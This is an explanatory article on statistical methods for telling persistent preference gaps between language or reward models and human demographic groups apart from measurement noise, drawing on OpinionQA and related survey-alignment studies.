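# Statistical inference for persistent preference divergence across many groups and prompts

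## What a persistent divergence is, and what kinds of noise resemble one

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that produces text in response to a request. Developers train it on a large body of writing and then on people's judgements of its answers. The trained model has preferences, at least in the thin sense that it favours some answers over others. For example, it declines certain requests, recommends certain courses of action and picks certain options in an opinion survey. People's preferences also differ, often with age, religion, country or politics, so a model's preferences can be close to one group's and far from another's.

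Principals are the people whose preferences an AI system should serve. A divergence is the difference between the system's measured preference and that of a group of principals. It matters most if it persists across topics, wordings and days. But an auditor sees only a limited set of questions, in a few wordings, with a few answers to each, and even a model with no real leaning away from the group will show some divergence in such a set. Telling a persistent divergence from an accident of measurement is a problem of statistical inference, which means reasoning from a sample to the larger population it came from.

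### The gap as an average over questions

Here, a question is the content that a person or a model has to answer, however it is phrased. A wording, or paraphrase, is one phrasing of a question and should not change its content. A prompt is the full text the model receives, which combines one wording of a question with one answer format.

For a question q, let m(q) be the model's average answer over all acceptable wordings and all repeated runs, and g(q) the average answer in the group. The gap on that question is d(q) = m(q) − g(q), and the quantity of interest is its mean over a population of questions:

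Δ = E[d(q)]

Positive and negative gaps cancel in this average, so the auditor has to score every question in the same direction, for instance by always using 1 for the more cautious answer. Averaging unsigned distances avoids the cancellation, but noise alone can then make the average positive.

The population in this definition is larger than the auditor's list of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide to testing language models, treats the questions in a test as random draws from an unseen, infinite "super-population" of similar questions. *New Report* (2026), on statistical models for AI evaluation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the listed questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar ones. Estimates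 of generalized accuracy need wider margins of error, and two models can differ clearly on the list without differing clearly in the wider universe. The same holds for preferences. The super-population is a fiction, and it is harder to justify if the auditor picked questions because she expected trouble there. In that case, the formulas below describe a population of troublesome questions, and further calculation cannot make the results apply to ordinary ones.

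As a hypothetical example, an auditor compares one language model with one group of principals, people over 55. She writes 100 questions about whether an assistant should comply with or decline a request someone might make, and scores an answer 1 for declining and 0 for complying. She phrases each question in 5 wordings and collects 20 answers from the model to each wording, 10,000 answers in all. The model's average score is 0.06 above the group's, so it favours declining six percentage points more often.

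The audit also uses three standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of values from their mean, and its square is the variance. The true gap has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions. The standard deviation is 0.10 across wordings of the same question and 0.40 across repeated answers to an identical prompt. The last value is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer when a model picks one option four times in five. The group's own average answers come from a survey of limited size, but we treat them as known exactly until the section on small and intersectional groups.

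### Three claims that "persistent" can make

The most common claim is that the average gap, Δ, is not zero. Most significance tests examine this claim, but it is weaker than it sounds.

A stronger claim is that the gap keeps its sign on most new questions. Suppose the true gaps in the audit follow a normal distribution with mean 0.06 and standard deviation 0.15. The model then leans towards declining on about 66 per cent of questions and the other way on the rest. The gap on a new question could easily fall anywhere between −0.23 and 0.35. More data would measure this spread more precisely but would not reduce it, because the gap really does vary between questions. An average gap can therefore be well established and still be a poor predictor of which way the model will lean on a new question. For the sign to hold on 90 per cent of questions with the same standard deviation, the average gap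 would have to be about 0.19.

The audit provides no evidence for or against the remaining claim, that the gap recurs in other models, because the auditor tested only one model. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns that findings rarely carry over from one model family to another, and advises researchers with fewer than five independent models to treat comparisons as descriptions of those models only.

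Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, found a pattern that recurred across models. They put ten questions from an international values survey to twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers, then placed the models on a two-dimensional map of national cultures. Two models refused too many questions to be placed, and the other ten all fell in the half of the map that represents self-expression rather than survival values. Their average position was close to where earlier researchers had found OpenAI's GPT models, though some single models were far from it. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent models would be. Three of the ten belong to one Chinese model family and two to one American family, and developers train most models on similar data by similar methods. The evidence is also limited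 because all ten models answered in English.

Any of these claims can be true when the others are false. A large gap on a few questions can make the average non-zero even if the gap has the wrong sign on the rest, and a gap with the same sign on nearly every question may be specific to one developer's training. From here on, a persistent gap means one that recurs on new questions, wordings and samples. Claiming that it also recurs in other models requires separate evidence.

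### Where the noise comes from

Five sources of error can produce a gap that looks persistent, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Source of error | What chance decides | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | Which questions end up in the audit | More questions |
| Wording | Which phrasings stand for a question | More wordings, or more questions with wordings of their own |
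| Output sampling | Which answer the model gives to an identical prompt | More answers, whether to old prompts or to new ones |
| Choice of respondents | Which members of the group answer the survey | More people from that group |
| Number of groups searched | Which group shows a large gap by luck | A correction for the number of tests, or fresh data on the group that stood out |

Unlike the other kinds of noise, false alarms from searching many groups do not become rarer with more data of the same kind. An auditor who tests twenty groups that do not truly diverge, using the usual 5% threshold, should expect about one false alarm, however large her samples.

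Output sampling adds noise because a language model composes text by drawing each piece at random from a set of probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, but turning it down to zero does not fully solve the problem. Lin points out that answers can still vary at zero, because of rounding in the hardware and silent updates by the provider, and that sensitivity to wording remains untested. Miller objects that zero temperature can also increase the variance between questions. Suppose the model's chance of choosing "yes" is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes a certain yes and every chance below it a certain no. This removes the random variation within questions, which averaging repeated answers would also have reduced. But it triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated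 answers cannot reduce that.

Nguyen and Ahmad measured noise from prompts and from sampling in the same study. They kept each survey question fixed and varied the instructions around it, using three tones and ten descriptions of the respondent. To measure sampling noise, they ran one version ten times. For each model and question, they added the two resulting standard deviations and divided the sum by the standard deviation between the models' average answers. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 usable model-question pairs, or 42 per cent. Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, a distance comparable to that between actual countries.

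The 42 per cent ratio describes a single run of a single prompt, and an average over thirty prompts is much steadier. Adding the two standard deviations also overstates the combined noise if the two sources of noise are independent, as the paper acknowledges. The "signal" in the denominator is the spread between models rather than the gap between a model and a group of people, so the ratio does not mean that 42 per cent of cultural gaps are illusory. The figures do show that one answer to one prompt is weak evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about the justifiability of homosexuality in 25 of 29 alternative prompts, although the standard deviation of its answers was only 1.23 on a ten-point scale.

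Refusals and rewordings that change the task can both distort an estimate of wording noise. Llama3.1-8B declined the questions on homosexuality and abortion under every prompt, and an analyst who coded refusals as "no variation" would rank those answers as perfectly reliable. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that prompt wording accounted for only 2.7 per cent of the variance of the average score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. He had excluded one prompt version that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so that many responses broke off before reaching an answer. If he had included that version and marked the broken answers wrong, the share would have been 70 per cent. Before estimating wording noise, an analyst has to check that the wordings ask for the same thing in the same format.

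### From noise to a standard error

If an auditor averages n independent values, each with variance s², the average has variance s²/n. Chance errors partly cancel, and the more values there are the better they cancel. In the audit this rule applies three times, because the data contain three layers of chance with different numbers of independent draws: 100 questions, 500 wordings and 10,000 answers. As long as the errors in the three layers are independent of one another, their variances add:

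Variance of the average gap = 0.15²/100 + 0.10²/500 + 0.40²/10,000

= 0.000225 + 0.000020 + 0.000016 = 0.000261

The square root, about 0.016, is the standard error, which is the standard deviation the average gap would have if the auditor repeated the whole exercise many times with new questions, wordings and answers. Messing bases his account of evaluation error on the same principle, dividing each component of variance by the number of draws that average it out.

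The observed average gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95 per cent confidence interval, here from 0.028 to 0.092. In a long series of such audits, about 95 in 100 intervals calculated this way would contain the true average gap.

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, here the assumption that Δ is exactly zero. The p-value is the probability of getting an average gap at least as far from zero as the observed one if that assumption is true. A gap of 0.06 is 3.7 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.0002. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and it doesn't measure how many individual questions have a gap with the same sign as the average.

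If the auditor treats her 10,000 answers as 10,000 independent observations, she divides roughly 0.40 by the square root of 10,000 and gets a standard error of 0.004, about a quarter of the correct one. Lin calls this mistake pseudoreplication and compares it to counting one participant who reads forty sentences as forty participants. In this audit the conclusion is the same either way, because 0.06 is far from zero under both standard errors. Had the gap been 0.02, the smaller standard error would have made it highly significant, while the correct interval would have run from −0.012 to 0.052. If the true average gap were zero, an auditor who used 0.004 would report a significant gap about 60 per cent of the time, instead of the 5 per cent she expects.

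Miller recommends avoiding this by averaging the answers to each question first, then computing the standard error from the 100 question averages. In the audit, those averages have a standard deviation of about 0.16, because noise from wordings and sampling adds a little to the 0.15 of real variation. Dividing by the square root of 100 gives 0.016 again, without having to estimate the three layers separately. However, this method does not show which layer to collect more data for next.

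### What extra data buys

The choice of questions contributes 86 per cent of the total variance of 0.000261, wording 8 per cent and output sampling 6 per cent. Output sampling contributes the least, even though repeated answers have by far the largest standard deviation of the three, because the auditor averages over 10,000 answers but only 100 questions.

| Questions | Wordings per question | Answers per wording | Total answers | Standard error |
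|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 20 | 10,000 | 0.0162 |
| 100 | 5 | 200 | 100,000 | 0.0157 |
| 100 | 50 | 20 | 100,000 | 0.0151 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 20 | 100,000 | 0.0051 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 2 | 10,000 | 0.0064 |

Collecting ten times as many answers per wording lowers the standard error by 3 per cent. Even with infinitely many wordings and answers, it would not fall below 0.015, the part that comes from having 100 questions. Asking ten times as many questions cuts it by more than two thirds. The last row is probably the most useful for a real auditor, because it needs no more model answers than the original design, with 1,000 questions instead of 100 and 2 answers per wording instead of 20. The extra human work is in writing 900 more questions and finding out what the group thinks about each.

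For an auditor who repeats the pseudoreplication mistake, extra answers make matters worse. With 100,000 answers to the same 100 questions, the standard error she computes shrinks to about 0.001 while the true one hardly changes, and her false alarm rate rises above 85 per cent. Messing found the same pattern in real data when he had language models judge 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between the answers of two models. He computed ordinary 95 per cent intervals from one judge and one prompt. The target value was the average over three judges and five prompts. The intervals performed acceptably with 100 matches, but with 2,000 they contained the target only 78 per cent of the time, because the extra matches had narrowed them around the result of one arbitrary configuration.

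Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, seems to support the opposite conclusion. Wang compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that output sampling usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging repeated answers made real differences much easier to detect. Part of the reason is that two similar models tend to do badly on the same questions, which keeps the difference between them fairly steady across questions. A gap between a model and a group is also a difference on the same questions, and single answers in the audit fit Wang's finding. Their sampling variance is 0.16, while the variance of the true gap across questions is 0.0225. But averaging the auditor's 100 answers per question has already removed most of the sampling noise, so the value of more answers depends on how many one already has. Likewise, in Miller's evenly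 spread yes-or-no example, a second answer per question lowers the variance by a third, and all further answers together lower it by at most another third.

Repeated answers also help an auditor tell a model that reacts to phrasing from one that answers at random. The auditor cannot do this with only one answer per wording. In *Brittlebench*, a test of how models cope with altered prompts, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) therefore treat their estimate of the prompt's contribution as an upper bound, because it includes any randomness in the output.

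The audit's three standard deviations are invented, and real ones differ a good deal between tasks and models. In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) gave five models numerical estimation tasks in 10 paraphrases and collected 25 answers to each prompt. Differences in what the prompt was asking for explained roughly 20 per cent of the variance in the smaller Llama models' answers and around 50 per cent in the larger models'. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) measured how many ideas models produced in a creative task, and attributed 34 per cent of the variance to repeated sampling and only 4 per cent to the prompt. Neither task measures a preference, so the figures do not transfer to an audit of groups, but they are a reason to run a small pilot in the actual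 setting before deciding how to spend the budget, as Messing also advises.

The most doubtful assumption in this arithmetic is that wording effects are independent across questions. The auditor wrote separate wordings for every question, so the effects of her 500 wordings largely cancel. Many real audits instead insert every question into the same handful of templates. If one template makes the model more likely to decline, it does so on all 100 questions, and adding questions does not average the effect out. In the extreme case, where the whole wording effect comes from five shared templates, the middle term becomes 0.10²/5 instead of 0.10²/500. The standard error rises to 0.047 and the 95 per cent interval runs from −0.03 to 0.15. With the same average gap of 0.06 and the same 10,000 answers, the auditor can no longer rule out a true gap of zero.

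## Sixty groups and a language model's survey answers

Researchers working with opinion polls normally paste each multiple-choice question into the same prompt template. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) established this approach in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* with a test called OpinionQA. It contains 1,498 questions, on subjects from guns to driverless cars, from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, ran between 2017 and 2021. They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and compared the answers with those of 60 US groups, each defined by one attribute such as age, income or religion. The models are long out of date, but researchers still use the method, and some have since scored reward models on the same questions.

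### From answers to an alignment score

The score compares two distributions for each question. The group's distribution is the share of its members who chose each option, after applying Pew's weights, which correct for kinds of people who are too rare or too common in the sample. For the model's distribution, the researchers list the options in the prompt under the letters A, B, C and so on, read off the probability that the model assigns to each letter as its next piece of text, and rescale these probabilities to add up to 1. Because they use these probabilities instead of collecting answers, the model's distribution has no output sampling noise. They leave out the option "Refused" and compare refusals separately.

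Most survey options have an order, and the distance between the two distributions should respect it. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that answers "not at all", yet several common measures treat both as equally wrong. Santurkar and colleagues therefore use the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. It is the smallest amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. For N ordered options it equals

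W = |F_m(1) − F_g(1)| + … + |F_m(N−1) − F_g(N−1)|

where F(k) is the share of answers that fall on option k or an earlier one, for the model (m) and the group (g). The largest possible value is N − 1, when the model and the group sit at opposite ends of the scale. Dividing by it makes questions with different numbers of options comparable, and the alignment score is

A = average over all questions of [1 − W/(N − 1)]

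A score of 1 is a perfect match. Suppose a group splits 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent over four options and a model splits 10, 20, 30 and 40. The running totals are 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90 for the group and 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 for the model. The differences of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30 add up to a W of 1.00, so the score on this question is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. With only two options, W is the absolute difference between the group's and the model's shares for either option, and the score is 1 minus that difference.

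### What OpinionQA found

None of the nine models matched the US public well. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public as a whole than any model was, and most models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats agree with Republicans on climate change. The base models, trained only to continue text, were closest to moderates, Protestants, Catholics and people on lower incomes. The OpenAI models trained further on human feedback were closest to liberal, well-educated and wealthy people. Every model was a poor match for people over 65, widowed people and people who often attend religious services.

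The newest model, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99 per cent of its probability on one option. Its answers resembled the most popular ones among liberals and moderates, but did not reflect the disagreement within those groups. When the researchers told models to answer as a member of a given group, scores rose modestly, but mostly by similar amounts for all groups, so the differences between groups remained. The closest group also changed with the topic. Even text-davinci-003, which leaned liberal on average, sided with conservatives on religion, so the gap did not have the same sign on every question.

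Santurkar and colleagues support these rankings with robustness checks instead of confidence intervals or significance tests. They repeated the analysis with the options in shuffled order and, on 500 questions, with extra instructions before the question. The scores changed slightly, but the order of models and groups stayed largely the same. The paper uses the word "significance" for the ratio of the highest group score to the lowest on a topic, which involves no probability.

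The choice of questions probably adds little random error here. If the score varied across questions with a standard deviation of 0.15, then 1,498 independent questions would give a standard error of 0.004. The true standard error is somewhat larger because Pew often asks long runs of related questions. The noise from question wording is unknown; measuring it would require several wordings of each question and a bootstrap over them. A small standard error also doesn't rule out a bias in the same direction on every question, and the alignment score is open to two such biases.

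### Models that choose the letter A

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) applied the same method to 25 questions from the American Community Survey. The US Census Bureau uses this survey to collect facts about people, such as their sex, whether they have health insurance and whether they gave birth in the past year. A language model has no true answer to such questions, so the results show what the method produces when there is no opinion to measure.

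The study covered 43 models, from small versions of GPT-2 to GPT-4. Real answers to the census questions differ greatly in how evenly they split. Men and women are almost equally numerous, while nearly everyone answers no to the question about giving birth. Normalised entropy measures this evenness, from 0 if everyone gives the same answer to 1 if the answers spread equally over all options. The entropy of the base models' answers depended much more on the model than on the question, largely because models tended to choose the option labelled A, whatever it contained. The researchers measured this A-bias as the probability of choosing A, averaged over all orders of the options, minus the 1/k that an unbiased model would give it among k options. All the models had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in the small ones, and further training on instructions or human feedback did not reduce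 it much.

Averaging over answer orders cancels a model's preference for a letter. Suppose a model chooses A 80 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question, whichever answer it labels. It answers yes 80 per cent of the time if "yes" comes first and 20 per cent if "no" does, which averages to 50. A model that answers yes 90 per cent of the time in one order and 70 per cent in the other averages 80, which is a real preference for yes. With more than two options, reversing the list is not enough, because a model that always chooses A would then seem to be split between the two ends of the scale. The auditor has to average over all orders, or over a random sample of them if there are too many.

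After this adjustment, the base models' answers were almost uniform on every question. The instruction-tuned models' answers varied more from question to question, but they were generally still more even than the census answers and not consistently closer to them than the base models' answers were. Every model's answers were closer to uniform than to those of the US population or any of the 50 states. GPT-4's answers were the most similar to the census answers, but they were closer to them than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions.

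People also react to the order of options, but there is little reason to expect the two effects to cancel when the model sees the same list as the respondents. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered Pew questions in five ways known to shift people's answers, including reversing the options, and in three ways that don't, such as adding typing errors. None of their nine models followed the human pattern on all five, and every model's answers changed significantly with at least some of the alterations that don't affect people.

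### Why an indifferent model looks closer to some groups

If a model has no preferences and splits 50/50 on every two-option question, its distance from a group in which a share p chooses the first option is |0.5 − p|. A group that splits 55/45 is 0.05 away and has an alignment score of 0.95, while a group that splits 80/20 is 0.30 away and scores 0.70. The model appears to represent the first group much better, but the scores differ only because the first group is more evenly divided.

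Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found, first in the census data and then in the Pew polls behind OpinionQA, that the more evenly a group's answers were spread, the higher its score. Among groups defined by income, ideology and religion, the most even answers came from people on low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics, who had seemed closest to the base models. Among groups defined by age and marital status, the least even answers came from people over 65 and widowed people, who had seemed badly represented. Three chat models, whose initial training had used the most computing power, did not fit the pattern at first, but they did once the researchers averaged over the order of the answer options.

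This explanation is strong for the base models but less conclusive for the liberal lean of OpenAI's later models. The Pew results shown in the reanalysis come from six Llama models that were not in the original study, and the reanalysis suggests only that the shift towards liberal and wealthy groups "could be an artifact".

Replication does not expose the error. Every indifferent model stays closer to the evenly divided group on new questions, wordings and samples, as long as the groups' answer patterns persist. Shuffling the options once per question, as Santurkar and colleagues did, is not enough either. If a model chooses A 70 per cent of the time and each question has one random order, its average distance is 0.20 from the 55/45 group and 0.30 from the 80/20 group. The ranking is unchanged, so the artefact alone can produce a ranking that is stable under shuffling.

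Option order can also distort scores that keep their sign, like those in the audit of people over 55. If the auditor had always listed "decline" as option A, a model that chose A four times in five, whatever the request, would score 0.80 on every question. Its repeated answers would have the audit's standard deviation of 0.40, and it would score 0.06 above a group that declines 74 per cent of the time. With more questions, wordings and answers, the auditor would only become more certain of the gap. If the auditor put "comply" first in half of the prompts, the model's average would drop to 0.50 and the gap would change to −0.24. The new gap is still a real difference in behaviour and may matter to the group, but it reflects indifference to the requests, not a preference for complying.

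Randomising the order therefore has to be combined with a uniform-answer baseline, the score that a 50/50 answer would get with each group. Suppose a model, after averaging over both orders, chooses the first option 60 per cent of the time. It scores 0.95 with the 55/45 group and 0.80 with the 80/20 group, while the uniform answer scores 0.95 and 0.70. The model's gain over the baseline is zero for the first group and 0.10 for the second, towards which it leans. The largest possible gains also differ, at 0.05 and 0.30, so an auditor should not rank groups by gain either. It's cleaner to compare groups that are equally lopsided in opposite directions, such as 80/20 and 20/80, because an indifferent model is equally far from both.

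### Why small groups look further away

The second artefact comes from sampling error in the human data. The auditor has to estimate a group's true split from a sample, and although the errors average out in a signed gap, they tend to increase an unsigned distance.

Suppose that both the model and the group are truly split 50/50. With n respondents, the group's estimated share has a standard error of 0.5/√n. For an error that follows a normal distribution, the average size without its sign is about 0.8 times the standard error:

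Expected distance ≈ 0.8 × 0.5/√n

This gives 0.056 for 50 respondents and 0.006 for 5,000, although the true distance is zero in both cases. The smaller group looks ten times as far away. Averaging over more questions makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this bias, because the expected error on each question is positive. The bias is largest when the true gap is small. With 50 respondents, a true gap of 0.10 is estimated at about 0.105 on average, and a gap of 0.30 hardly changes.

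The polls in OpinionQA had between about 2,500 and 10,200 respondents, so a group making up 2 per cent of the smallest poll would have about 50 members. The bias is negligible for people over 65, but it could contribute to the low scores of a small religious group such as Mormons.

An auditor can estimate this noise floor by randomly splitting the group's respondents into two halves and measuring the distance between them. For the group of 50 above, the halves would differ by about 0.113 on average, which is twice the noise floor because both halves are noisy and each has only 25 people. Halving that distance gives the noise floor of 0.056, which the auditor can compare with the group's distance from the model.

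The two halves can also provide an estimate with no upward bias, if the auditor is willing to work with squared gaps. If g₁ and g₂ are the averages in the two halves and m is the model's average, she calculates

(m − g₁)(m − g₂)

for each question and averages the results. The errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel on average and leave the true squared gap. With 50 respondents and a true gap of 0.10, the ordinary squared gap averages about 0.015, half as much again as the true 0.010. The product averages 0.010. Single products can be negative, which is a sign that the correction is working. If m is also a noisy estimate, the auditor needs to split the model's answers in the same way.

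A permutation baseline tests instead whether a group's members answer differently from the other respondents. The auditor shuffles the group labels among all respondents, keeping each person's answers together and each group at its original size, and recalculates the distances. Repeating this a thousand times shows how far from the model a random set of 50 respondents tends to be. If the real group is further away than 95 per cent of the random sets, its members probably answer differently from the rest. The test does not show whether the group's gap from the model is zero.

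Measuring the distance from each person separately also keeps group size from biasing the result. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) uses people's ratings of texts and predicts the distance between each person's rating and the model's from that person's demographic group, while allowing for texts and people that are unusually hard to match. A small group then has a wider margin of error, but its size doesn't increase its expected distance. The drawback is that disagreement within a group now counts as distance from the model.

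### Calibrated answers and internal knowledge

Researchers working with newer models have tried to improve the score as well as measure it. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models, including versions of Claude, Llama and Qwen, on 92 questions from three surveys, 38 of them from OpinionQA. They fitted a regression that converts the probability a model gives to an option into an estimate of the share of people who choose it. On questions not used to fit the regression, this raised alignment by 16.3 per cent on average. Adding a demographic description to the prompt did not consistently improve alignment.

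Part of that gain may come from flattening the answers. The regression uses a model's probability for an option, but not the question's content. If those probabilities contained no information, its best prediction would be the same value for every option, which is the uniform answer. The size of the gains fits this explanation. One method built each distribution from five sampled answers, which would miss a true 50/50 split by 0.19 on average. With this method, calibration raised the five main models' average score on the OpinionQA questions from 72.5 to 89.1 out of 100. When the models stated a whole distribution themselves, the average score rose only from 83.5 to 86.7. Scoring a uniform answer on the same questions would show how much of the improvement reflects knowledge of people's opinions.

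Before calibration, the same five models scored 76.8 with very conservative people, 83.9 with moderates, 83.7 with liberals and 80.7 with very liberal people. The uniform-answer artefact would produce this fall towards both ends. The difference between the two ends might be a real lean, but the test set had only four to six questions per group, and Kambhatla and colleagues found few significant effects of calibration for single groups, despite testing many.

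A model's answers may also understate what it has learned about people. *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, by Jahanparast, Hong and Chang, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, reports predictions of the opinions of 22 demographic groups from models' internal activity. These predictions matched human answers 52 to 66 per cent better than the models' outputs did. The information appeared in the middle layers, and the researchers traced the loss to the last step, which converts internal activity into words. A near-uniform answer therefore does not prove that a model lacks information about a group. Outputs are still the right thing for an audit to measure, because principals receive only the outputs.

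A model could match the groups' answers on every question and still miss the links between questions, for instance that groups with more support for one policy have less for another. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested whether models reproduce these links. They put 193 questions from the World Values Survey to phi-3, a small model prompted with descriptions of ten groups, and to OpinionGPT, which was trained on text written by members of such groups. OpinionGPT came closer on single questions, but neither approach fully captured the links. Checking the links can also help catch an indifferent model, because answers that are always 50/50 show no links.

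### Which gaps survive the controls

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (September 2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested directly for both kinds of distortion in 23 open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters. The models rated how polite, intimate or offensive a text was on a five-point scale, and the researchers used the OpinionQA measure to compare these ratings with those of 971 people. When given no demographic description, the models were on average closest to White and college-educated raters. Their average score was higher with White raters than with Black raters, by 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. Gender made almost no difference.

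Sample size is a severe problem because each text had only about six ratings across all groups. Even a model that exactly matched a 50/50 population would be 0.19 away on average from four raters drawn from it, and 0.50 away from a single rater. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore kept one random rating per group for each text and repeated the comparison 20 times. Most of the base models' gaps shrank substantially, and a few changed sign. The racial gap also shrank in the instruction-tuned models, but it kept its direction in all of them.

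The second control addressed the spread of the models' answers. It gave a model credit only if its most probable option was also the group's most common one, so spreading probability across the scale did not raise the score. The base models' gaps again mostly closed, while the instruction-tuned models' racial gaps remained and were often larger. This is much better evidence of a persistent gap than the raw score, but some doubts remain. A group whose members agree with one another is easier to match under both controls. The options also always appeared in the same order. The researchers argue that the models had no position bias, because their choices followed the human ratings, but A was also the most common human rating, so a mild preference for A would be hard to detect.

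The gaps also varied with the task, the educational one more than the racial one. All 12 instruction-tuned models were closer to White than to Black raters on politeness and intimacy, but only 9 were on offensiveness. On offensiveness, 9 of the 12 were closest to raters with a high-school education or less, the reverse of the overall educational pattern.

The researchers then told each model to answer as a member of a group and scored its answers with and without this instruction against the same human ratings, so the number of raters can't explain any change in the score. Telling instruction-tuned models to answer as a Black rater lowered their score against Black raters' ratings by 0.033 (95 per cent interval 0.020 to 0.048). On offensiveness, Black raters gave ratings 0.052 above the overall human average on a scale from 0 to 1, but the instruction raised the models' ratings by 0.080.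 A similar increase improved the scores on politeness, where the models' ratings had started far too low, at 0.38 against a human average of 0.58. But only 5 of the 11 group descriptions moved the politeness ratings in the direction that the group's own ratings differed from the average.

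## Seven reward models that rank the same groups alike

A reward model scores answers. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use its scores to train a language model to produce high-scoring answers. A lean in one reward model can therefore spread to many language models. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) applied the OpinionQA method to seven open reward models, using the same 60 groups and 493 questions with ordered options. The models matched the public to very different degrees but ranked the groups in a similar order. This is evidence that the divergence recurs across models, a kind of persistence that the audit of a single model could not address. The strength of that evidence depends on what else the seven rankings have in common.

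### From rewards to shares of answers

A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, r. Developers commonly fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)]

If two answers' rewards differ by 1, the model predicts that 73 per cent of people prefer the one with the higher reward. Elle extended this formula to survey questions. The reward model gives every option a reward r, and each option's share is exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all options (the softmax). The alignment score then compares these shares with each group's, as it did for language models.

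The shares depend on the size of the reward differences as well as the order of the rewards. If a developer divided every reward by ten, the ranking of answers would stay the same, but a 73/27 split would become 52/48. Multiplying by ten would put nearly all the probability on one option. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) warn in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* that the scale is arbitrary and differs widely between models. When they swapped "he" for "she" in sentences about occupations, the reward changed by 0.002 on average in one model and by 27 in another. Softmax would turn the first difference into an even split and the second into near certainty.

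Elle distinguishes absolute alignment, the score itself, from relative alignment, how a model's scores rank the groups. Absolute alignment depended mostly on the model. On PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people rated chatbots' answers, the score for all respondents together ranged from 0.732 for the reward model Beaver to 0.930 for Pythia-7B. Arbitrary differences in scale could produce part of that range.

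Elle considers relative alignment more important because preference training depends on which answers score higher, not on the scores themselves. But that argument is about the order of answers, and rescaling a model's rewards can change the order of groups while leaving the order of answers the same. For example, a model that splits 52/48 is closer to a group that splits 55/45 than to one that splits 80/20. Multiplying its rewards by ten makes it split 73/27, which is closer to the 80/20 group.

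### One agreement, two statistics

Elle ranked the groups for each model, from 1 for the best match to 60 for the worst, and averaged the ranks over the seven models. People from the American South, people with less formal education and people with incomes below $30,000 were among the better matches. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views were among the worse matches.

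If the models ordered the groups at random, every group's average rank would tend towards 30.5. The Friedman test measures how far the average ranks spread around that value. For m models and n groups, with R_j as the average rank of group j, the statistic is

T = 12m / [n(n + 1)] × the sum over all groups of [R_j − (n + 1)/2]²

With 60 groups and independent random orders, T averages 59 and exceeds 78 about one time in twenty. Elle obtained a T of 295.7, with a p-value below 0.001.

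The largest possible T is m(n − 1), here 7 × 59 = 413, which occurs if all seven models rank the groups identically. Dividing T by this maximum gives Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between 0 and 1:

W = 295.7 / 413 = 0.716

Random orders don't give a W of zero, because seven random ranks never average out completely. They give about 1/7, or 0.14.

Elle also reports Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two rankings at a time. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one reverses the other and 0 if they are unrelated. Seven models form 21 pairs, and the average correlation over all pairs was 0.67. This looks like a second piece of evidence, but it follows from W:

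Mean correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1) = (7 × 0.716 − 1) / 6 = 0.67

The Friedman statistic and the mean correlation therefore express the same result on different scales. The correlation measures how strong the agreement is, while the p-value mainly reflects the number of groups and models.

Elle repeated the calculation within each attribute, for example ranking only the five income groups against one another. The last column below gives the standard deviation that the mean correlation would have if seven models ranked the groups at random.

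| Attribute | Groups | Mean correlation | Standard deviation under random orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attributes | 60 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| Income | 5 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Political party | 4 | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| Age | 4 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Gender | 2 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Education | 6 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Ethnicity | 5 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Citizenship | 2 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

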